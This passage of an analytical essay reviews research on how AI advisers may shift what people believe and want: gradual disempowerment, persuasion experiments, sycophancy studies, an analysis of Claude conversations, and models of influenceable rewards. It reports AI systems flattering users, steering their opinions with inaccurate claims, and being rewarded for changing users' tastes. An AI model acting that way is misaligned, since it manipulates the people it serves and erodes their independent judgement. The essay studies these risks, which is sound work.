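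For this to work, she must be able to ask more than one adviser the same question, and to leave one that has served her badly without losing years of personal records. She also needs a way to judge the answers. She can check forecasts against what happens, but on questions of value she has only her own values to judge by, and her first adviser may have spent five years influencing them.

The advisers must also have different biases. Suppose each of three advisers has a 20 per cent chance of hiding a serious drawback. If their failures are independent, all three will hide it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they learned the same bias from similar training data, that figure rises to 20 per cent, and their agreement will falsely reassure her.

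The same problem affects elections. Suppose that each of 1,001 voters has a 55 per cent chance of picking the better of two budgets, independently of the others. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that such small advantages add up, and in this case the majority would be right about 99.9 per cent of the time. If everyone instead follows a single adviser that is right 90 per cent of the time, each voter is much more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 90 per cent of the time. The actual loss would be smaller because real voters read the same newspapers and so were never fully independent.

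Competition can itself produce a shared bias, because companies supply what customers reward. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay about how people might lose influence to AI, describes a market where customers prefer advisers that flatter them and their political side. Because truthful advisers make the companies look bad, companies gradually stop offering them and may end up deceiving themselves about this. The essay describes this scenario as coherent but not very likely. Customers will insist on accuracy wherever they can check it, and the habit might carry over to other subjects. If it does not, competition will protect people's factual beliefs about a reservoir, for example, much better than their views about its worth.

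### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI changes how much institutions depend on people. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms pay workers, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers to fund them and rely on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

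If AI can do work better or more cheaply than people, competition will push firms and governments to replace them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen even if no AI seeks power and each system does what its operators ask. People might at first grow richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. Later, they might be unable to compete with AI for land and energy.

The comparison with Marx has a weakness. Strikes worked because industrial employers needed workers. The reforms that proved Marx wrong took place in societies that depended on the labour of the people who benefited, so they are weaker evidence about what will happen to people whose labour nobody needs.

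Goldstein and Salib reply that democratic leaders would still need people's votes, even if those people produced little. If one company owned all the AI labour, a majority could tax it heavily or take it over. They also reject the comparison with oil-rich "rentier states", which can neglect their citizens because they do not need to tax them. The original analysis of such states concerned income from abroad, whereas taxes on AI would come from domestic owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. Norway also has a responsive government despite its great oil wealth.

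The votes may well be enough to keep people fed. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the problem to politics, because citizens who live on state payments have less power over the state. A commenter defending Kulveit under the critical essay points out that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve, because she can't earn more as a worker who loses her savings can. Giving citizens more political power would help, but it would also leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. The better Goldstein and Salib's answer works, the more the outcome depends on what shapes voters' preferences.

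### How AI could come to make the culture that forms wants

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They borrow from theories of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete to spread. Some ideas spread because they help the people who hold them, like a good recipe or a way of settling disputes. Others spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, both kinds have needed people to remember them and pass them on. This limited the damage from harmful ideas, because a community with ruinous ideas tended to lose out to its rivals, and its ideas tended to disappear with it. Ideologies that led to genocide could still spread, but one that killed all its own followers could not last.

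AI could remove that limit by creating, choosing and spreading ideas itself. The printing press changed how ideas travelled, but people still wrote the books and decided which to read. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over these roles willingly. AI can offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and it makes personalised songs and stories cheaply. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, people who avoid it will miss more of what their friends are talking about. Societies also take time to learn what to be wary of, as they did with spam and online radicalisation.

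Ideas that AI can easily understand and repeat would then have an advantage. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' posted conversations with Sydney and newspaper articles about it entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting were enough to make a model from another company behave similarly. Kulveit and colleagues consider the harm small, but see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. The case is limited evidence for their larger claim, since people did much of the spreading and nobody showed that Sydney changed what anyone wanted.

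Speed is a separate danger. Websites already test different versions of their content to find the one that holds attention longest. AI could test political and moral ideas in the same way, trying far more versions than human preachers or campaigners could. Even if it selected only for human appeal, it might find ideas that are both attractive and harmful, and spread them before people learned to resist them.

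Kulveit and colleagues note in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. The modern Western belief that individual freedom is central to a good life would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible in many earlier cultures. If AI makes most of the culture, it will do much to shape the preferences by which people judge that culture, so they might not notice any decline. Human culture as a whole could flourish while having little influence on where society goes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists use modern tools to produce more elaborate work and reach more people, while their cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

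### Criticism and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, and that AI could remove this constraint. But it argues that people will still own most of the wealth, so AI will have to make what they want to buy. It also argues that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

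Kulveit replies that this takes preferences as given, when culture is to some extent "what the consumers are made of". He claims that anonymous accounts run by people with very little money have influenced what Elon Musk thinks, despite his wealth. The critic answers that people will own the AIs that produce culture, and that powerful people who adopt ideas that make them less effective will lose power. The person replying for Kulveit doubts that ownership will help much, because companies that compete for attention will produce clickbait whoever owns them. The argument that people copy the successful also relies on people still recognising success. In a society that had come to admire total absorption in AI companions, people would copy those who were most absorbed.

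Another commenter points out that the French court read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because no writer on its own side was as witty. AI would make wit easy to produce, so even if groups that favoured AI rule paid for 99 per cent of all content and their opponents for 1 per cent, both sides' work might be about equally engaging, and readers could pick the message they liked better. This argument gives good reason to doubt that the volume of content alone decides what people believe. It is less reassuring about what people want, because readers would choose according to tastes they had already acquired.

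The critic also thinks that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, with help from AI, whereas a sudden seizure of power might not. In self-described "rough notes", the critic guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people may not recognise some of the harms at all, in which case extra time would not help.

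### Correcting mistakes with altered wants

Voters who remove a government because things are going badly need some standard of "badly", and some standards barely depend on culture. Hungry people will object to hunger whatever an adviser has taught them to enjoy, so elections should continue to correct failures of that kind. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and culture as an example of how companies can harm the public. The same example also shows that liberal societies can recover, since many eventually restricted smoking. Researchers could count the deaths from lung cancer, which killed smokers however much they had come to like cigarettes.

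Other losses are visible only to people who still have their old preferences. Suppose that the AI running a town's budget closes the youth orchestra and pays for personalised music lessons at home. At first, 700 of the 1,000 residents would vote to bring the orchestra back. Ten years later, after everyone has got used to making music alone, only 100 would. A fair election would then leave the orchestra closed, and the result would not show whether the residents had outgrown it or lost something valuable. Elster raised this difficulty about preferences that adapt to what is available.

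An influence can also make people less likely to push for corrections without changing their opinion of the orchestra. The workers Karasek studied became less active in politics when their jobs became more passive. Residents who leave the budget to an AI for ten years may still want the orchestra but lose the habit of campaigning.

A liberal can fairly answer that societies have always lost customs that nobody later misses, and that preserving them all would be oppressive. But earlier societies had help in noticing the losses that mattered, because their members got their wants from different sources. Bowles quotes Marx on the "incessant struggle" between schoolmasters and priests over the French peasants of the early nineteenth century. A peasant who distrusted the schoolmaster could learn the case against him from the priest, and vice versa. Elections, courts and a free press let such a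 dissenter persuade a majority, but they don't create the differences in wants that lead people to dissent.

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future of many communities that govern themselves in different ways. This would help if the communities also got their ideas from different sources. But if the same few AI systems taught and entertained all of them, their members could come to want the same things even under different constitutions. The liberal case depends on there being enough people whose wants AI has not shaped in the same direction, and Kulveit and colleagues' cultural argument is strongest if few such people remain.

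## How much AI changes what people want: the evidence

Kulveit and colleagues' cultural argument depends partly on how strongly AI influences each user. Researchers have tested this in large experiments since 2023, mostly by measuring opinions about public policy, which are easier to ask about than values and may also be easier to change.

It helps to distinguish changes in beliefs, choices, preferences and values. If a resident learns that a proposed reservoir will cost twice as much as she thought, one of her beliefs has changed. If she then gives £5 to the campaign against it, she has made a choice, which she might not repeat. If from then on she ranks the reservoir below mending the old pipes, she has a new preference. If she comes to care about wild valleys in general, one of her values has changed. Each of these changes can happen without the next. An opinion such as "the council should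 build the reservoir" depends on both beliefs and values, so a changed survey answer does not show which of the two changed.

### Opinions about public policy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults how far they agreed with a political statement, before and after a conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

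Four leading models of the time raised participants' agreement by 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message. When the researchers contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Telling a model to give facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the listener added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

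These results suggest that the chatbots mostly changed what people believed about the policies. Many participants may have been like Yudkowsky's Fred, who would still want the diamond but ask for a different box once he knew where it was. This is an inference from which strategies worked, since the experiments did not measure participants' values.

Fred is worse off if the information is false. A language model, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all the chatbots' claims as accurate. But the accuracy of the most persuasive version of GPT-4o fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent when it was instructed to rely on information. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

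### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In three of its four experiments, 4,055 participants discussed UK policies by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary people recruited online moved opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters included four world champions, who had helped choose the issues and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. Their average rose by one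 point, which could easily have been chance.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write like a person, limiting it to about 55 words every minute and a half. Normally it answered in under a second, with messages of almost 300 words. The limit reduced its fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved.

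The sceptical view imagines an adviser that foresees a person's response to anything it might say. The AI's measured advantage seems instead to come from the quantity of argument it produced, with no sign that it understood its listeners unusually well. The small gain from personalisation in the earlier experiments is consistent with this. Both results come from conversations of about ten minutes with models from 2024 to 2026, so they are a poor guide to the influence of an adviser that has known someone for years.

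The number of arguments is itself a problem, because listeners could not check them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate ones.

In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, after a median of ten months. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 replied. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, which was longer than those in earlier studies of AI conversation.

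The timing of persuasion could decide a vote like the town's, which 41 residents could have reversed. Suppose the 1,000 residents' opinions of the AI budget are spread evenly over a 100-point scale, and everyone above 50 votes for it. If someone arranged for every resident to have a persuasive conversation just before the vote, a shift of 12.9 points would turn about 129 noes into yeses, enough to decide a vote that close. If the same conversations took place ten months earlier, the remaining shift of 1.9 points would turn only about 19, which is too few.

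### Donations and candidates

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could change what people did. They gave each of 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, some participants talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, others talked to an AI, and a control group had a conversation about something else. The canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7p compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21p.

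About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, although the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pence. A lasting preference for helping the charity should have affected the second decision too, so the experiment is better evidence that the first conversation changed what people chose than that it changed what they wanted.

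People's opinions are also a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations did less to move people to political action. A large shift of opinion in an experiment therefore does not show that anyone will behave differently.

Choosing a candidate is somewhere between the two. Lin and colleagues found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). A ranking of candidates is a preference in the full sense, but it too can change because of a belief. A voter who learns that her favourite plans to close the local hospital may switch candidates even though she wants the same things as before. Hackenburg and colleagues list candidate choice among the high-stakes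 decisions on which AI may be more or less persuasive than it was with a £1 donation.

### Writing with a biased assistant

A writing assistant can influence people without seeming to argue, unlike a chatbot that openly takes a side in a debate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had configured to favour one answer. The assistant affected the opinions these people expressed in their posts and in a survey straight afterwards.

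Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues followed this with two more experiments, published in 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and users' attitudes converged towards the AI's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists topics including standardised tests in schools, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the assistant's suggestions moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and people of all political leanings were affected. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

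*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing alone search their memories for something to say. With an assistant, they start from a suggestion, decide whether it is good enough, and build on it. Writing alone, someone who has never thought much about whether felons should vote might remember a cousin who went to prison, or a burglary. If the assistant first offers a sentence about public safety, she may never think of either.

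This makes it harder to say what changed. If a participant had no settled attitude beforehand, the assistant helped form an opinion rather than replace one. Other participants may have moved away from firm views on the death penalty, which is closer to a change of values because opinions on that subject often express a moral conviction. A survey at the end of a writing task cannot show whether a participant's new answer is a conviction or just an effect of the paragraph they have finished writing.

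### Flattery

A flattering chatbot adopts the user's position. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time, on average.

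They then measured how the flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI, over eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. These differences were larger, about 2 points and 1.5 points respectively, among 804 people who only read about an invented conflict and imagined themselves in it. The final version, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in Science, has three experiments and 2,405 participants.

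Both groups in the live experiment talked to an AI, so the half-point difference is between two kinds of AI advice. The experiment did not measure how either kind compares with asking nobody. Participants also reported their intentions to apologise immediately, and such intentions can change within a day.

A participant who no longer wants to apologise to her sister may value her as much as before but believe that her sister should apologise first. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this in the transcripts, where the flattering AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. The change would still be harmful if the belief is false, and participants were poor judges of whether it was. They rated the flattering answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again. As with Bob and the conspiracy theories, users' satisfaction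 rose with the same influence that made their satisfaction unreliable as evidence.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes nearer to measuring a change in what people want. It reports five studies with 3,075 people. In one, researchers randomly assigned participants to talk to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group had no AI. Over time, the flattering AI made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding.

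If friends come to seem tiring beside a chatbot that always agrees, people may choose their friends' company less often. That preference would be endogenous, like the taste for short clips. The study's design suits this question better than most because it includes repeated use and a group without AI. But it measured how people felt about their relationships over three weeks, and someone can find friendship tiring for a few weeks and still consider it one of the best things in life.

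### What users hand over to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people use AI outside experiments, which put them in situations that researchers invent. It studied 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

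They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. By values they mean guiding principles that hold across many situations, rather than passing preferences. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead her about what lives there. It could press her, without her noticing, to put economic needs above a forest that matters to her. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks.

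Sharma and colleagues could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they used AI models to classify them. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of the three kinds of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, including dependence on the AI and personal vulnerability. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarised them.

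More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels, since a rating of "mild" counts as a success even if a person would have said "moderate". Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

The ratings measure potential, which for values means the extent to which a user left moral judgements to Claude. A conversation was rated mild if the user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on moral questions, moderate if Claude became the judge of right and wrong, and severe if the user systematically handed over moral judgement. Anthropic gives the rates in its summary of the research.

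| Potential for distorted value judgements | Share of conversations | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | about 1 in 70 | The user sometimes asks what Claude thinks is right, but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | about 1 in 210 | The user asks Claude to say whether they are a good person |
| Severe | about 1 in 2,100 | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance |

Together, these make up about 2 per cent of conversations. Severe cases are rare, but at the rate found, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have almost 50,000 of them. All three kinds of distortion were most likely in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8 per cent of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one. The figure was less than 1 per cent for software development, the most common subject.

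In the conversations that raised concerns about values, users typically asked Claude whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude replied with confident verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes telling the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Anthropic concludes that users voluntarily gave up their own judgement and that Claude went along with it.

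Leaving a judgement to someone else is different from changing one's values. A woman who asks Claude whether her partner treats her badly may want help applying a standard she has held all her life. If Claude applies that standard, she may learn something without her values changing. But Claude could instead apply a different standard, and her values would change if she adopted it, even though the conversation could look identical.

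### Why a transcript cannot settle it

Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases in which this potential had been realised, using signs such as regret or action on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, including users who took up conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them. They found distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, often messages that Claude had drafted and the user regretted sending. They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

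This result is weak evidence that Claude leaves people's values unchanged, and Sharma and colleagues warn against drawing that conclusion from it. People seldom state their values to a chatbot, so the researchers usually had nothing to compare a new judgement with. They also looked at each conversation separately, so the data would not show a user realising months later that the advice had gone against her values.

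A person who regrets a change in their values still holds some of the old ones. If the woman in the forest example sincerely came to care only about economic growth, she would have nothing to regret. The search could therefore find changes that failed or wore off, but it would miss any that were complete. In a separate sample of rated conversations, the researchers found signs of distorted value judgements in some, and users had rated these well below average. But as the researchers note, regret was often the sign that had put a conversation in that group, so low ratings are to be expected.

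Even a full record of someone's conversations with Claude would not show what she would have valued without them. She might have come to care about growth anyway, after losing her job or reading a newspaper. Researchers could estimate this only by comparing her with similar people who had not used the AI, preferably in a study that randomly assigned who used it. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials for this reason, along with interviews and studies that follow users over many conversations.

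The researchers also found that, among more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of approving ratings than average. Companies use such ratings in training, so Claude might learn to encourage this kind of exchange. To test that, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer and had a preference model, the part of the training system that predicts which answers people will like, choose the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices were about as disempowering as replies picked at random. The toy model of Carroll and colleagues shows that training can reward influence over users, but this preference model neither rewarded nor penalized such influence much.

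The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The researchers could not tell which, so the rise is poor evidence that Claude's influence on each user grew.

### From one conversation to years of use

The table sorts the main results by what changed and shows how soon the measurements stopped.

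| What changed | Study | Compared with | Straight afterwards | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100 | One month: 36–42% of the effect left |
| Opinions on policy | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A chat about something else | 12.9 points out of 100 | Ten months: 1.9 points |
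| One donation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A chat about something else | 21p more out of £1 | Four and a half months: no detectable effect |
| Willingness to repair one conflict | Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | A non-flattering AI | Half a point lower out of 7 | Same session |
| Feelings about dealing with people | *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Other AIs, and no AI | More effort, less satisfaction | Three weeks |
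| Value judgements | Sharma and colleagues | Nothing | No actual distortion detected | Same conversation |

None of these studies shows that AI changed a lasting value. The largest and most careful ones concern opinions, and the only one designed to study values could not observe them. The 12.9 points do not prove that AI is changing what people care about, because the experiment did not measure that. The lack of evidence also does not show that AI leaves values unchanged, since hardly anyone has looked for a change with a method that could find one.

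How well the short-term results predict the effects of long use depends on what happens when conversations are repeated. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same subject. Each adds 10 points at first, and 40 per cent of the total survives from one month to the next. The effect then levels off at about 17 points just after each conversation and almost disappears within a few months of the last one. But if every conversation also left 1.5 points that never faded, those points would add up to 90 after five years, almost the whole scale.

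The follow-ups do not show which of these pictures is right. Part of the effect does seem to last, because 1.9 points remained after ten months, whereas an effect that shrank each month to 40 per cent of its previous size would have practically vanished. But participants in each experiment discussed a different issue every time. Nobody has measured whether a tenth conversation about the reservoir moves a person as much as the first, and by then she would probably have heard most of the arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation as a topic for future research.

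AI's influence could be weaker or stronger in daily life than in the experiments. The researchers paid people to sit through long political conversations that many would otherwise avoid. They also told the AI to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant asked about recipes or rent has no such instruction. Outside the experiment, people also hear from colleagues, relatives and opponents. On the other hand, the participants had no prior relationship with the AI. Someone who has relied on the same assistant for five years may give its opinion as much weight as a friend's, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective.

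Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of longer use that found no discernible lasting benefit to users' psychological or social well-being. The title of one, by Luettgau and colleagues, states that people "readily follow personal advice from AI" but are no better off for it. So AI can influence what people do beyond a single chat. But these trials measured how people felt and functioned, and someone's values could change a lot without making them happier or sadder.

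Some slow influences would escape all these methods. The Swedish workers in Karasek's study became more passive in politics after years in passive jobs, though nobody had tried to persuade them of anything. An experiment testing one day of such work would probably have found no effect. If AI changes values mainly through what people stop doing for themselves, researchers would need to follow users and comparable non-users for years, rather than measure the effect of a ten-minute conversation. That is becoming harder because each year fewer people have never used AI.

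## How a change in wants could be assessed

A study that followed users and non-users for years could show that AI had changed what people want. Anyone deciding whether the change was good would still have to choose whether to judge it by the old wants or the new ones. In Carroll and colleagues' model of influenceable rewards, this choice remains even when everyone's wants are fully known.

### Ten evenings of music

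Carroll and colleagues' model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts: a set S of states of the world, a set Θ of cognitive states the person could be in, a set A of actions available to the AI, a transition function T, and a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to state θ′ if the AI takes action a when the world is in state s and the person is in state θ. Different reward functions can give the same step different scores, and nothing in the model determines which score to use.

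Suppose an AI chooses the music a woman hears on ten evenings. She rates an evening of classical music 5 and one of jazz 2, but two evenings of jazz would change her ratings to 9 for jazz and 1 for classical. If the AI plays only classical music, her tastes stay the same and her ratings total 50. If it plays only jazz, the total is 20 by her original tastes, 90 by her final tastes, and 76 by the tastes she has on each evening (two evenings at 2 and eight at 9).

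Jazz is much worse than classical by her first tastes and much better by either of the other measures. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Her case fits because her first tastes favour classical on all ten evenings and her later tastes favour jazz on all ten. If jazz has only made her rate more generously, some of the gain from 50 to 76 is not real.

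### Eight ways to choose whose tastes count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with its own rule for choosing the reward function. The table applies them to the ten evenings, assuming that without the AI the woman would play classical music herself.

| Notion | Tastes that count | Choice | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each evening | Jazz | The AI gains by changing her tastes whenever later ratings repay the cost |
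| Final reward | Those she ends with, applied to every evening | Jazz | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | Classical | Her tastes may get locked in, or she may end up in a life she dislikes |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each point without the AI | Classical | The AI has no reason to help her improve on them, and some harmful influence can still pay |
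| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each evening, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Classical | Often the AI can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, one evening at a time | Classical | The AI is less capable and may still influence her |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Either | Someone has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have; none may rate the plan below doing nothing | Classical | Doing nothing may be the only plan that qualifies |

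A recommender system that maximises clicks over time comes close to optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model may get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of a privileged reward.

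The fault in initial reward is less obvious. An AI that serves only a person's first wants can still have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man also called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. He would hate being a poet. An AI that serves his initial ambition would still push him into poetry and keep him there, changing his wants and making him miserable.

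Making the AI plan less far ahead helps in some cases. Over three evenings, jazz earns 13 points by the tastes of the moment and classical earns 15, so an AI that planned only three evenings ahead would leave the woman's tastes alone. Over four evenings, jazz earns 22 and classical earns 20, so the AI would influence her tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where the change is permanent, real-time reward favours influence once the AI plans far enough ahead, provided the new tastes give a higher average reward in the long run. But short planning can also be harmful. Clickbait earns attention immediately and reduces trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning.

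ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to permit only influence that is "unambiguously" desirable. What it permits depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If the woman would otherwise play classical music, each jazz evening scores 3 points lower than a classical one by her first tastes, so the rule forbids even one. Suppose instead that she would otherwise sit in silence, which both sets of tastes rate 0. A plan with k evenings of jazz then scores 50 − 3k by her first tastes and 10 + 8k by her later ones. Every plan scores higher than silence by both sets of tastes, but no plan scores higher than another by both, so the rule cannot choose between them.

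Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive notion of the best plan exists when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without such a theory, much as societies combine people's preferences despite proofs that no perfect method exists. They also note that their model's reward functions can rate what happens to a person but cannot directly rate a change in what that person wants. If the woman regarded an unrequested change of taste as a loss of 30 points, the score for jazz would fall from 76 to 46, and classical would score higher.

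### Limits on how far an AI may move people

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, builds on this model and adds limits of that kind. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, but only through plans that respect five meta-preferences. It should not set the person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and the result should be one the person endorses afterwards. It should also stay within a budget for influence and avoid making the person's factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

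The influence budget compares the person's expected preferences with those they would have under a baseline, and adds up the gap over time. In the music example, jazz rises by 7 points and classical falls by 4, a gap of 11 if one adds the changes. The gap lasts for eight evenings, so the total is 88. Under this formula, a small permanent change eventually exceeds any fixed budget, while a large brief one may not. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at each step and describe the cap as a limit on speed. As written, the cap limits how far apart the two sets of preferences can be, so it would allow a sudden change within that limit.

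They leave open both the size of the budget and the baseline. For a teaching system, they suggest comparing the pupil with one who has a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. An AI can do little to help an addict if it isn't allowed to move them far from where the addiction would have led.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) extends the question to whole populations. In its simulation, every user has an assistant that keeps a model of the user's values. At each step the assistant moves its model part of the way towards the user's current values, at a learning rate λ. The user's values drift at random and also move towards those of their neighbours, towards whatever suits the changing environment, and towards the assistant's model. This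 last pull has strength α, which the paper calls alignment strength. Because the assistant's model lags behind the user, the assistant pulls people back towards their past values.

If the environment changes at a steady pace and everyone in a group changes together, these rules imply that assistants multiply users' lag behind the environment by 1 + α/λ. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, users trail five times as far behind as they would without assistants. They may not notice, because in the simulation they trust an assistant that agrees with them even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants with a fixed alignment strength risk locking values in, and that more adaptive ones may be better.

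This result assumes that the simulated environment has a best set of values, which avoids Carroll and colleagues' problem because an outside observer can see who has fallen behind. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims, and that resisting a social process can be a moral necessity. A person who keeps opposing cruelty in a society that has come to accept it would count as out of date in their model. The simulation also uses no data about real users, so it shows how lock-in could arise but not how likely it is.

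### Baselines, reflection and indifference

Byrnes's review of proposed definitions discusses a stopgap from another alignment researcher, Max Harms. It would compare a person's values with what they would have been had the AI done nothing, and penalise the AI for any difference. Harms admits that this would discourage even a benign conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks the problem is bigger than that, because plain facts can also change what people want, though he later added that he might be overstating the problem. If a resident turns against a reservoir when she learns its true cost, she has changed her mind for a good reason, and an adviser that kept the cost from her would be useless.

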